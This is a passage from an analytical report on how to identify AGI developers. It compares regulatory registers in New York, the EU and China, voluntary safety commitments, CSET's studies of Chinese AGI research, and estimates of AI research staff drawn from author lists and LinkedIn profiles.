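The law can apply to a company based in any country if its model is developed, deployed or operating in New York, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. But a company that adapts someone else's open-weight model would probably not appear on the register, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required computing power.

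The revenue threshold could leave out an important AGI project. If Safe Superintelligence trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but had little revenue, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to register. It would have to publish a report on the model only when it released the model. The law also exempts New York universities doing academic AI research, and it applies only to nongovernmental bodies. The register would therefore omit a secret military project, which Fitzgerald and colleagues could not have detected either.

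The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires companies that register to give every name under which they do business, their main address and their offices in New York. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, or one with a publicly traded parent, the threshold is 50%. OpenAI would therefore have to name the foundation that owns about a quarter of its shares, while Google's filing would show little about its parent company's investors. An investor with 5% of two private developers would appear in both filings.

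Researchers may never see this ownership information. The state must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details, but the law does not clearly require it to name their owners.

In mid-November 2026, outsiders could not yet identify any company registered under New York's AI safety law. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted that neither the law nor the state's announcement named any company and that the portal was behind a login. Press reports name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that will have to register, but only because they are expected to meet the law's thresholds.

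Even a bare list of names would be informative. Epoch AI could not establish whether Google or OpenAI had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If both companies register, outsiders will know that each believes it has trained, or begun training, at least one model above that threshold, although the list will not identify the model.

The penalties for not registering are modest. The state can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document, and up to $3 million for each later one. A large frontier developer without a current filing is also barred from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, which may be a stronger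 incentive to register. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a state spokesperson declined to explain how officials would act against companies that fail to register.

Regulators will learn much more than the public. Every three months, large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. Officials could learn from these summaries about systems that a company has built but not released. The summaries and reports of serious incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2028 the state must produce a yearly report on incidents, but it will anonymise and combine the information, so the report will not help anyone identify developers.

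### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's RAISE Act, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, with independent audits added.

Neither law appears to create a public register of developers. A researcher could compile an unofficial one for California, because each large frontier developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states require identical frameworks, so a developer could use one document for both. The list would need checking, because some companies below the thresholds have published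 frameworks voluntarily.

### The European Union's list of models

The EU's AI Act has a much lower compute threshold than New York's law and no revenue test. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* reports that the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, counts a model as one if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵ FLOP.

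According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, only providers whose models pose a systemic risk have to notify the Commission. They have two weeks to do so after a model meets the conditions for this classification, or after it becomes known that it will. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can argue against the classification when it notifies the Commission.

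The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, and it explains in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. These criteria are closer to the idea of AGI than a compute figure is, but they concern an existing model's capabilities rather than its developer's aims.

*Article 52*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not seem to have published the list yet. Because the list covers models, a reader would have to group the entries by developer to count companies. It may also differ from Epoch AI's list for the same threshold, since developers may never have offered some of the models on Epoch AI's list in Europe.

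The Commission has identified many more developers than it has named. On 29 August 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients at the time, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

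More than 30 companies must be missing at least 30 summaries between them, well above AI Accountability Lab's estimate of 20. The regulator apparently knew of developers that the lab had missed. The two may also have disagreed about which models need a summary.

### China's register of services

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, keeps the longest of these lists. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies have to file with it before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules set no compute or revenue threshold. The regulator publishes each service's name, the company behind it, its province or city, and the filing date. It reported 302 services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later, so the total is probably much higher now.

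Many of the registered services are for a single industry, such as law or medicine. A company can also have several entries, so the number of services is a poor guide to the number of developers. The rules do not cover organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence would therefore have to file only if it launched a service for the public there.

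### Companies that chose to sign

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul organised by the British and South Korean governments. They promised, among other things, to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. By February 2025 the British government's list had grown to 20 companies: 11 from the United States, three from China, two each from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada and France. No signatory counts as British, because Google's signature covers DeepMind.

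Inflection signed the Seoul commitments two months after its deal with Microsoft. Its signature is good evidence that the company still existed, but not that it was still developing frontier models.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, and the EU published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. The Commission's list of 1 August 2025 had 26 companies that had signed the whole code, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Eight of the 26 were American, many of the others were European, including Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and none was Chinese.

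Six American companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors at the White House on 29 September 2026. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is not legally enforceable.

| List | What goes on it | Condition for inclusion | Public entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York register | Companies | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | None as of 12 November 2026 |
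| EU systemic-risk list | Models | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Apparently none yet |
| China's register | Services | Offered to the public and able to influence opinion | 346 by March 2025 |
| Seoul commitments | Companies | Signature | 20 by February 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Companies | Signature | 26 by August 2025, plus xAI in part |
| White House accord | Companies | Signature | 6 in September 2026 |

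### Which companies appear on more than one list

No company can yet appear on all six lists, because the New York and EU registers list no names publicly. The American companies that signed at the White House are also unlikely to be on China's register, since developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China. The three voluntary lists are easier to compare and together contain 38 companies.

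| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| All three | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI (only one chapter of the EU code) |
| Seoul and the EU code | Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral |
| Seoul and the White House accord | Meta, Nvidia |
| Seoul only | 01.AI, G42, Inflection, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| EU code only | 18 companies, including Aleph Alpha and ServiceNow |
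| White House accord only | None |

Politics explains much of who signs. Meta refused to sign the EU code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act, which Meta must still obey. A list of frontier developers based on the code's signatories would therefore omit Meta and include small companies that have never trained a model near the frontier. South Korea hosted the Seoul summit, which probably helps explain why Naver and Samsung signed. Nvidia, best known for making chips, signed the White House accord, but Microsoft and Amazon did not.

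None of the six lists records whether a company is trying to build AGI. Signatures are an imperfect substitute, judging by the eight companies that Aguirre says have declared AGI as their aim. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed all three voluntary documents, Meta signed two, Zhipu AI signed one, and Alibaba and DeepSeek signed none. Relying on signatures would miss two of the eight and add 32 other companies, though some of the 32, such as Amazon, may also be pursuing AGI. China's register should include Alibaba and DeepSeek, because both offer chatbots to the Chinese public and so have to file with the regulator, but using it would also add hundreds of services, most of them with no apparent connection to AGI.

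## Reading Chinese publications for signs of work on AGI

China's register of AI services lists hundreds of products but does not show which of the companies behind them want to build AGI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have looked for that information in Chinese scientists' writing. They search for papers and announcements in Chinese and English, sort them by the route to AGI they might support, and record the people and institutions behind them. William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources, and his colleague Huey-Meei Chang have led this work.

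### The 2022 list of organisations

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, tried to identify who in China was working towards AGI and what steps they were taking. They preferred the phrase "general AI", which follows the Chinese word order, because they thought "AGI" wrongly implied a copy of the human mind. They used it to mean broadly capable AI that can work on its own in new situations, whether or not it matches humans. This is close to the 2020 survey's definition of AGI.

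They named ten organisations for each of three routes:

- Machine learning with large amounts of data and computing power. The list includes Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.
- Brain-inspired AI, which borrows from biological brains or tries to copy them in detail. Several of these organisations map animal brains.
- Brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine, and chips that imitate the brain's structure. One company, NeuraMatrix, says openly that it wants to increase the mental abilities of healthy people.

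The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences appears twice in the list, so there are 29 different organisations. Hannas and colleagues chose them for their professional standing, achievements, published research and declared aims, and described the result as a starting list.

An organisation could be listed without pursuing AGI itself. Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, for example, is on the list for a centre that plans to treat depression with brain implants. CSET later collected 4,078 Chinese papers on brain-computer interfaces and found that only a few were specifically about AGI. Most of the organisations listed for work on these interfaces are probably not AGI developers, though their research may help one.

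### A database and a warning system

Hannas and colleagues put the organisations into a database. They added Chinese presenters at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors they found by searching Chinese journals for keywords. An analyst could use the database to draw networks of who worked where and who had written papers with whom.

Hannas and colleagues also built a prototype "watchboard" to warn analysts of new developments. Software would search the database, large collections of papers and news feeds for 100 to 200 keywords in both languages, and alert analysts to any matches. The draft keywords ranged from "transfer learning" to "mind uploading". Analysts would also look for broader signs, such as a concentration of computing power, a well-known researcher disappearing from public view, or increased breeding of laboratory monkeys. Hannas and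 colleagues accepted that they had no precedent for judging which signs would come before AGI.

Hannas and colleagues at CSET tested their searches on a project that Baum had left out of his 2017 survey, the artificial brain project that Hugo de Garis ran at Xiamen University until 2011. In 2021 they found that the university had a revived AI institute and that Goertzel was a visiting professor there. The university's researchers had written 93 papers with Tencent, 46 with Huawei and 24 with Baidu, which is evidence of collaboration but not of work on AGI. Hannas and colleagues found no major AGI programme, but they called this "a distinction without a difference" because they believed the university was moving back towards AGI. A count of projects depends on that distinction, and the evidence does not clearly show a project that Baum should have listed.

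Hannas and colleagues at first missed a bigger development in Wuhan, where the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced plans for a general AI platform in May 2021. There had been earlier clues. One school at Wuhan University had published 1,249 AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020, the second-highest total in the country. Two other Wuhan scientists had won grants worth $13 million between them, almost as much as the combined value of the 118 other grants for AI and brain research that the researchers had found from the same national fund for 2018 and 2019. The researchers had seen the two grants at the time but set them aside as outliers. A keyword alert might have caught the announcement, but someone would still have had to recognise what the grants meant.

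The watchboard seems never to have become a permanent service. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues estimated that it needed about 11 staff, six of them readers of Chinese, and offered to pass their methods to any non-commercial American or allied organisation willing to run it. No organisation is publicly known to have accepted. In 2023 CSET said that its labour-intensive methods were unsustainable without automation and wider institutional support. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) were still calling for "a broad monitoring effort" in *China's Embodied AI*. In July 2026 *Peer Watch*, CSET's web page for its research on China and similar countries, listed reports and testimony but no watchboard.

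### The 2023 study of 850 papers

The 2022 list relied heavily on what scientists and institutions said about themselves. In July 2023 CSET published a study of what Chinese scientists had researched, using papers from 2018 to 2022. That period began just after the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan that included general AI.

The researchers started with a dozen topics they considered important for AGI, such as memory, perception, common sense and learning from very few examples. They wrote search terms for each in both languages and found about 500 papers. After removing those purely about neuroscience, they scored the rest. A paper received two points if an expert judged it significant, and one point each for a highly ranked journal, a national funder, many citations and many downloads. The researchers then looked for other work by anyone who had written a paper with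 at least three points. Further searches, using the names of leading scientists, funding codes and institute websites, brought the collection to 850 papers.

These papers had more than 2,000 authors, whose affiliations included 370 Chinese institutions. Peking University had the most papers, with 153, followed by the Institute of Automation with 152, Tsinghua University with 139 and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 104. Seven of the 12 most prolific institutions were in Beijing, and the others were in Hangzhou, Suzhou, Nanjing, Xi'an and Dalian. CSET thought Beijing might be developing AGI research for testing and use elsewhere, especially in Wuhan.

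CSET credits five Beijing institutions with 70% of the papers. That figure is too high because it counts a paper twice if its authors belong to two of the five. Such double counting was probably common. Xu Bo, one of the most prolific authors, directs the Institute of Automation and is also a dean at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CSET reports that the 370 institutions averaged 3.9 papers each, which makes about 1,440 institutional credits for 850 papers. The five had about 41% of those credits, which is still a large lead for one city.

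CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously". The papers show that Chinese scientists were working on every topic that CSET had linked to AGI. But scientists everywhere study memory, vision and common sense, and CSET did not run the same search for another country, so it is hard to know whether 850 papers is a lot. The researchers also discarded thousands of papers on routine applications, such as self-driving cars and facial recognition, so the collection can't show what share of Chinese AI research is related to AGI. The 61 papers that discuss AGI itself are better evidence of interest in the goal.

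To check the 2022 list, CSET looked for the 20 organisations it had named for machine learning and brain-inspired AI. It found 17, with an average of 25.2 papers each, and took this as support for its earlier choices. The check was not independent, because the researchers had partly searched by the names of scientists from their earlier work.

### Doubts about language models, and AI with a body

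*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, January 2025) described widespread doubts among Chinese scientists that language models alone could lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compared China's progress with language models to climbing Everest when the goal is the Moon. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, expected larger models to keep improving but thought that human-level AI would also need to be "embodied in the world".

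The researchers looked for the same doubts in papers published since 2021. They found 78 that appeared to deal with both AGI and language models, kept 63 and highlighted 24. Several of the 24 are about making language models cheaper or more reliable rather than finding another route to AGI, and one is about using ChatGPT in economics. The scientists' public statements are stronger evidence that they want alternatives.

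The December report covers embodied AI, which learns by interacting with a physical or simulated world, for example through a robot. Chinese papers on the subject increased from 2023 and jumped in the spring of 2025. Tsinghua University had the most, with 43. Hannas and colleagues argue that China can pursue useful robots and AGI at the same time, since many of its leading scientists think AI needs a body to become general. They concede that the research might only produce better robots. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025), in *Embodied AI*, emphasise more immediate reasons for the investment, including a sluggish economy and an ageing population, and describe a lead in AGI as a benefit "in theory". Growth in these papers is therefore weak evidence of a growing effort to build AGI.

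### Five projects or 370 institutions

CSET's counts for China are much larger than the 2020 survey's:

| Source | What it counts | Number in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 survey | AGI projects led from China | 5 |
| Hannas and colleagues, 2022 | Organisations on at least one of three routes | 29 |
| CSET, 2023 | Institutions with at least one relevant paper | 370 |
| CSET, 2023 | Authors of relevant papers | More than 2,000 |

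Most of the difference arises because CSET considers a broader range of work relevant. For example, its 2022 list includes the Tsinghua centre that built the Tianjic chip, but Fitzgerald and colleagues left that centre out of their total. An institution could be counted among the 370 for a single paper on computer vision.

The count also depends on the unit used. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence as a project, while CSET counted the Institute of Automation, to which the centre belongs. Baidu Research and Tencent AI Lab are on both lists. CSET's list is longer but omits He4o, the programmer's project on GitHub.

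The effect of reading Chinese is hard to separate from the effect of when a search took place. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no mention of AGI as a research interest on Tencent's website in 2020, but in July 2021 the company's AI laboratory described research on games as a key step towards AGI. Alibaba's research academy announced a similar aim for one of its models in June 2021. Researchers who read Chinese were more likely to notice these statements, but both came after the 2020 search.

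One of the survey's omissions is hard to explain by a language barrier. Horizon Robotics, a Beijing chip company, opened a "General AI Lab" in California in 2018, and its English job advertisements gave the mission as "to build artificial general intelligence". If those advertisements were online by 2020, the survey should probably have included the lab.

Some problems with names remain even for people who read Chinese. Many different characters have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet, and some English-language journals print only an author's initials. CSET could not match 30% of the first authors in English-language publications to their names in Chinese characters. Without that match, it is easy to merge two people or count one person twice.

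### What a search of papers misses

Counting papers favours universities. No company is among the 12 most prolific institutions in the 2023 study, and the only company in the top 25 in the embodied AI study is China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications firm. Someone who used only papers might therefore conclude that China's AGI research was mainly academic. Model databases have the opposite bias, and using them alone might suggest that the research was almost entirely commercial.

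Papers are also a poor guide to funding priorities. They often name a funder, but not how much it paid or what else it supported. Paper counts can also hide the size of grants like the two large ones in Wuhan, because a project with a hundred times more money does not publish a hundred times more papers.

CSET acknowledges that countries do not usually publish strategic research. Its researchers also could not read the full text of Chinese theses, although the titles suggested that more theses than journal papers might be relevant. Even a published paper may not show what the research is for. Work on memory in robots, for example, could be aimed at AGI or at a better warehouse robot.

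### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Since papers cannot settle what the Chinese government wants, analysts argue mainly from official documents, company statements and spending.

The Jamestown Foundation traces AGI in national strategy back to the 2017 plan, which included research on the theory of general AI. It sees a steady progression from there through two Communist Party Politburo meetings on AI, in 2018 and April 2025, to the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which has milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It thinks Beijing wants both to spread AI through the economy and to make breakthroughs at the frontier, and that each helps the other. If so, a focus on applications is not evidence against an interest in AGI.

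Chinese bodies below the top level of government have continued to refer explicitly to AGI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024, and Shanghai launched an AGI research programme in April 2025. But the Jamestown Foundation concedes that Xi Jinping did not use the term in his 2018 speech, and the AI+ plan does not mention AGI either.

Translation can also make it unclear whether a publication refers to AGI. In their report on language models, Hannas and colleagues note that translators render the same Chinese phrase as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. A 2023 policy from the Beijing city government refers to "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems", so the term also covers existing chatbot technology. An official who promotes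 "general AI" may therefore mean only large models. A guide to grading embodied AI, which China's National Library of Standards issued in October 2024, is less ambiguous because its final stage is AGI, but it is weak evidence of a race because a grading scale has no budget or deadline.

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a race "powerful, yet misleading" and contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly argues that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI, and that they discuss AGI less than American developers do. It names the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions. These exceptions matter because Alibaba had more notable models in 2025 than any other Chinese company.

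Spending is the best evidence against the view that China is in an all-out race to build AGI. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for a single year. There is no publicly known Chinese programme of that size, and no visible national effort to pool money and computing power behind one AGI project. China could still be making a slower or cheaper attempt.

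More recent official decisions are consistent with both views. Premier Li Qiang's annual work report included embodied AI for the first time in March 2025, and the Party's Central Committee selected it for faster development that October. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, wrote in April 2026 that the benefits China's policymakers see in embodied AI include economic growth, military power and "(possibly)" AGI.

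New models have weakened the claim that Chinese laboratories are not interested in the frontier. In a 2026 article, The Wire China described Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 as a shock to people who had read Beijing's focus on economic uses as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled". These models are good evidence of the laboratories' abilities, but a company can pursue AGI without its government making that a priority. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* helps by asking about policymakers, laboratories and investors separately. There is strong evidence that some laboratories and leading scientists want AGI. There is also good evidence that the central government wants to lead in AI, but much weaker evidence that it is racing to AGI.

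Analysts also disagree about why China emphasises applications. American Affairs, a policy journal, suggests that spreading AI widely may be a sincere choice rather than a fallback from frontier work. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that Chinese laboratories still want more high-end chips and have reorganised their work around the shortage. A better supply of chips could lead them to put more effort into very large models if the shortage is the main reason for the emphasis, but it would make less difference if Beijing really wants applications.

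## Staff lists, author lists and job moves as evidence of shared personnel

Researchers can map the connections between AI developers in any country, much as CSET's database allowed for Chinese scientists, using staff pages, the author lists of technical reports and the career histories that people post on LinkedIn. How connected the developers look depends on what counts as a link:

- **One person in two projects at once.** Information can pass easily between the projects, especially if the same person leads both.
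- **A former colleague.** Someone who has changed jobs brings skills and acquaintances along, but may have no further dealings with the old employer.
- **A common parent.** If one institution owns both projects, its managers can tell them to cooperate, even if the two staffs have never met.
- **A formal collaboration.** This is direct evidence of cooperation, but only on the work that the two organisations have agreed to do together.
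- **A shared director or investor.** A person or company with a seat on two boards, or a stake in two developers, may be able to learn about both and influence both.

### The links among the 72 projects

Fitzgerald and colleagues give ten examples of links between projects on their 2020 list.

| Projects | What connects them | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCog and SingularityNET | Ben Goertzel led both, and SingularityNET used OpenCog's technology | Shared person |
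| AIXI and DeepMind | Marcus Hutter, who led AIXI, was on leave at DeepMind | Shared person |
| Blue Brain and Human Brain Project | Henry Markram started both, and they had a common research strategy | Shared person |
| ANSNA and NARS | Patrick Hammer worked on NARS and created ANSNA | Shared person |
| Sigma and Soar | Paul Rosenbloom, who led Sigma, had earlier been a joint leader of Soar | Shared person, in the past |
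| DeepMind and OpenAI | They did safety research together | Collaboration |
| Animats and NNAISENSE | They worked together | Collaboration |
| ACT-R and Leabra | An earlier project, SAL, had combined the two | Collaboration, in the past |
| China Brain Project and Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence | Both belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Common parent |
| OpenAI and Microsoft Research AI | Microsoft owned one and had invested in the other | Parent and investor |

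These ten links involve 18 projects, a quarter of the list. Fourteen of the projects form seven separate pairs, and the other four form a chain. Hutter connects AIXI to DeepMind, safety research connects DeepMind to OpenAI, and Microsoft connects OpenAI to Microsoft Research AI. Only the link between AIXI and DeepMind depends on a shared person.

Five of the ten links depend on a shared person, and they vary in strength. Goertzel's is the strongest, because he was leading both projects at the time. Hutter's is also fairly strong, because he was working at DeepMind while still leading AIXI. Rosenbloom's is weaker, because his role at Soar had ended. Hammer's two projects, NARS and ANSNA, were both at Temple University in Philadelphia, so ANSNA may have been closer to an offshoot of NARS than to an independent project that shared a researcher.

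Fitzgerald and colleagues also mention that Hammer drew on the work of Jeffrey Hawkins, who led HTM. Including HTM would bring the total to 19 projects, but Hammer's use of Hawkins's work does not show that the two worked together.

### "Many" connections or "some"

The 2020 survey's summary describes "many" of the projects as interconnected, while its main text refers only to "some interconnections". The second description fits better, because the survey names a link for only ten of the 2,556 possible pairs among its 72 projects.

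The ten links are only examples, and the survey's entries record at least one more, the partnership between the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative and Cerenaut Research. Adding it brings the number of linked projects to 20, or 28% of the list. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not code connections as one of their seven attributes, so they had no fixed rule for finding them, and the other 52 projects may have unrecorded links.

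Fitzgerald and colleagues observe that the projects new to their list tended to have fewer connections, which made the field look less connected than it had in 2017. In the examples, 17 of the 33 projects carried over from Baum's list have a named link, compared with only one of the 39 new projects, ANSNA.

The available evidence probably explains part of this gap. Fitzgerald and colleagues had known the older projects for longer, and several of their examples update links that already existed in 2017. Many of the older projects were also at universities, where researchers publish their co-authors' names, while a small company on Crunchbase may name only its founder. Still, the finding is plausible, since a start-up with a few employees has fewer people who could also work elsewhere.

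The claim of many connections is much more convincing for the larger projects. Of the six medium-large or large projects, all but Vicarious have a named link. It is reasonable to call the biggest developers of 2020 well connected, although the two in Lausanne had no named link to DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft Research AI.

Fitzgerald and colleagues take the links as a sign that the community is at least partly working together towards common goals. The two current collaborations and Goertzel's joint leadership support this, but Rosenbloom's former job and the old SAL project do not show that anyone was still cooperating in 2020. Two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences might also have worked together, but sharing a parent does not establish that they did.

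### Counting researchers from author lists

A more systematic study would start with everyone who works at the organisations, so it needs an estimate of their number. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000 researchers. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether governments could keep track of the people able to build superintelligence.

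They started by adding up the names on six technical reports and announcements:

| Model | Developer | People listed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 |
| **Total** | | **2,708** |

Scher and colleagues then raised the total to about 5,000 to allow for people they could not count, because Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail and other companies may also have suitable staff. This allowance makes up nearly half of the estimate. They call the higher figure conservative, meaning that they would rather overstate the number of people a government would have to track.

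They also believe that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. Their main evidence is an interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory. He guessed there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with an enormous amount of computing power to develop a frontier model. One executive's guess about whom he would trust is weak evidence of how many people have the necessary skills.

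Author lists are a poor substitute for staff lists, as the DeepSeek figure shows. Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the same report for Stanford's Hoover Institution in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. They counted 197 authors, not 199, because the report groups people by role and lists two of them under two headings. Of the 197, only 150 had a research or engineering role. The other 47 prepared data or worked on business and legal compliance.

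Companies also change whom they credit as authors. DeepSeek's first paper, in January 2024, had 86 authors and separately listed 53 people in business, compliance, data annotation and design. Its second, that May, had 156 authors, including data annotators and business staff. Of these, 107 had a research or engineering role. If all 86 authors in January had such roles, the technical team grew by about a quarter, while the author list grew by 81%.

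Author counts also depend on which document is used. OpenAI's safety report for its o1 model had 265 authors, a little over half the number credited on GPT-5. Some of the difference may be real growth, but the two documents also describe different work. A researcher who moved from one company to another between two reports could be counted twice, which would inflate the total of 2,708.

A company could avoid these problems by publishing its own figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that frontier companies track how many AI researchers they have, how senior they are and how widely their performance varies. These measures are meant to help detect AI systems taking over research, which could let a few people do work that once needed many. If that happens, a falling headcount will no longer be a reliable sign that a company is doing less.

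### Estimating staff from LinkedIn profiles

People who could do this research also work outside the companies known for it. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for them in consultancies that offer machine-learning services. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403, which had about 3.27 million employees on LinkedIn. They estimated that 1,121 of those employees were machine-learning researchers, with an 80% confidence interval of 252 to 3,165.

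The definition covered only people who could build and train a language model from scratch, turn a written method into working code, and find out why training had gone wrong. It excluded people who only ran existing models for clients.

The method had four steps:

1. Two reviewers read 585 LinkedIn profiles and agreed on who met the definition. There were 153 who did and 432 who did not.
2. The researchers tested keyword searches and AI models on those profiles, and kept the three best searches and three AI models.
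3. They applied these six tests to the consultancies' staff. For firms that were too large, or for which they had only total counts from the keyword searches, they simulated individual results.
4. A statistical model combined the six results. It allowed for tests that tend to make the same mistakes, and for how common such researchers were likely to be in a firm of that size.

On the hand-checked profiles, the combined test correctly identified 79% of the researchers and 92.6% of the others. It wrongly classified the remaining 7.4% as researchers, and 7.4% of 3.27 million people is about 240,000, more than 200 times the final estimate. Most people who pass the test would be false positives because researchers are so rare in these firms.

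The last step corrects for this, which makes the result depend heavily on the assumed share of researchers. The assumed share was 10% on average for firms with fewer than 100 employees, and 0.1% for those with more than 10,000. In a simplified calculation, passing a test with this accuracy multiplies the odds that someone is a researcher by about 10.7. This raises the probability from 10% to about 54% in a small firm, but from 0.1% to only about 1% in a very large one.

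These assumptions fail badly for AI companies. When Schons and colleagues tried the method on Anthropic, which had about 2,000 employees, it gave an estimate of nine machine-learning researchers. They call this implausibly low, and explain that they had no individual profiles for Anthropic and had set their assumptions for consultancies. The assumptions may be the bigger problem, because the estimate for OpenAI also seems too low, even though they had individual profiles for it. Their three AI models identified 397, 454 and 845 researchers at OpenAI, but the final estimate was 96, when OpenAI credited 470 people on GPT-5 alone.

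The estimate for consultancies is more credible, though very uncertain. The researchers found no sign of suitable staff at 126 of the 403 firms, while 81 firms accounted for almost 80% of the total. They also gave eight organisations a three-day research task, and independent reviewers recommended five, two with conditions. This confirms that some consultancies can do such work, but it does not confirm the estimate that 1,121 people can.

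Schons and colleagues searched only in English and relied on Crunchbase and LinkedIn, so they probably missed firms outside Western countries and researchers without public profiles.

### Where DeepSeek's authors had worked

Career histories can show where an organisation's people came from. Zegart and Johnston studied the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that records the institutions named on each author's publications, and found where 201 of the 223 had studied or worked.

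Of the 201, 111 (55%) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. About a quarter (49) had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train leading AI researchers at home, and that the United States educates others who then take their skills back to China.

The first conclusion is well supported. The second is subject to selection bias. Everyone in the sample had worked on papers for DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so it is unsurprising that most of those who had been to the United States were back in China. The study can't show how many Chinese researchers go to the United States and stay, because those who stay would not normally write papers for DeepSeek.

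Tracking a sample of researchers chosen in advance captures those who stay as well as those who leave. Carnegie Endowment (2025) did this with 675 top-tier AI researchers from a 2020 study, the Global AI Talent Tracker, to see whether Chinese researchers based in the United States were going home.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published the same two researchers' update of their DeepSeek study, covering seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with a known affiliation, 145 (54%) had been only at Chinese institutions, almost the same share as before. The number with an American affiliation rose from 49 to 80. But the share of authors with no known affiliation rose from 10% to 24%, so the update's findings depend more on the assumption that those authors resemble the rest.

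The study provides much less evidence of links between AI developers. Its list of American institutions has 65 entries, most of them universities and hospitals. Google and Intel are on the list with one DeepSeek author each, and another author had spent time at Microsoft Research in Britain. The most common connection was with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with 53 authors affiliated with the academy or one of the 153 institutions under it. The academy is so large that a shared affiliation with it does not connect DeepSeek to either of the academy's two projects on the 2020 list.

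### Errors in career records

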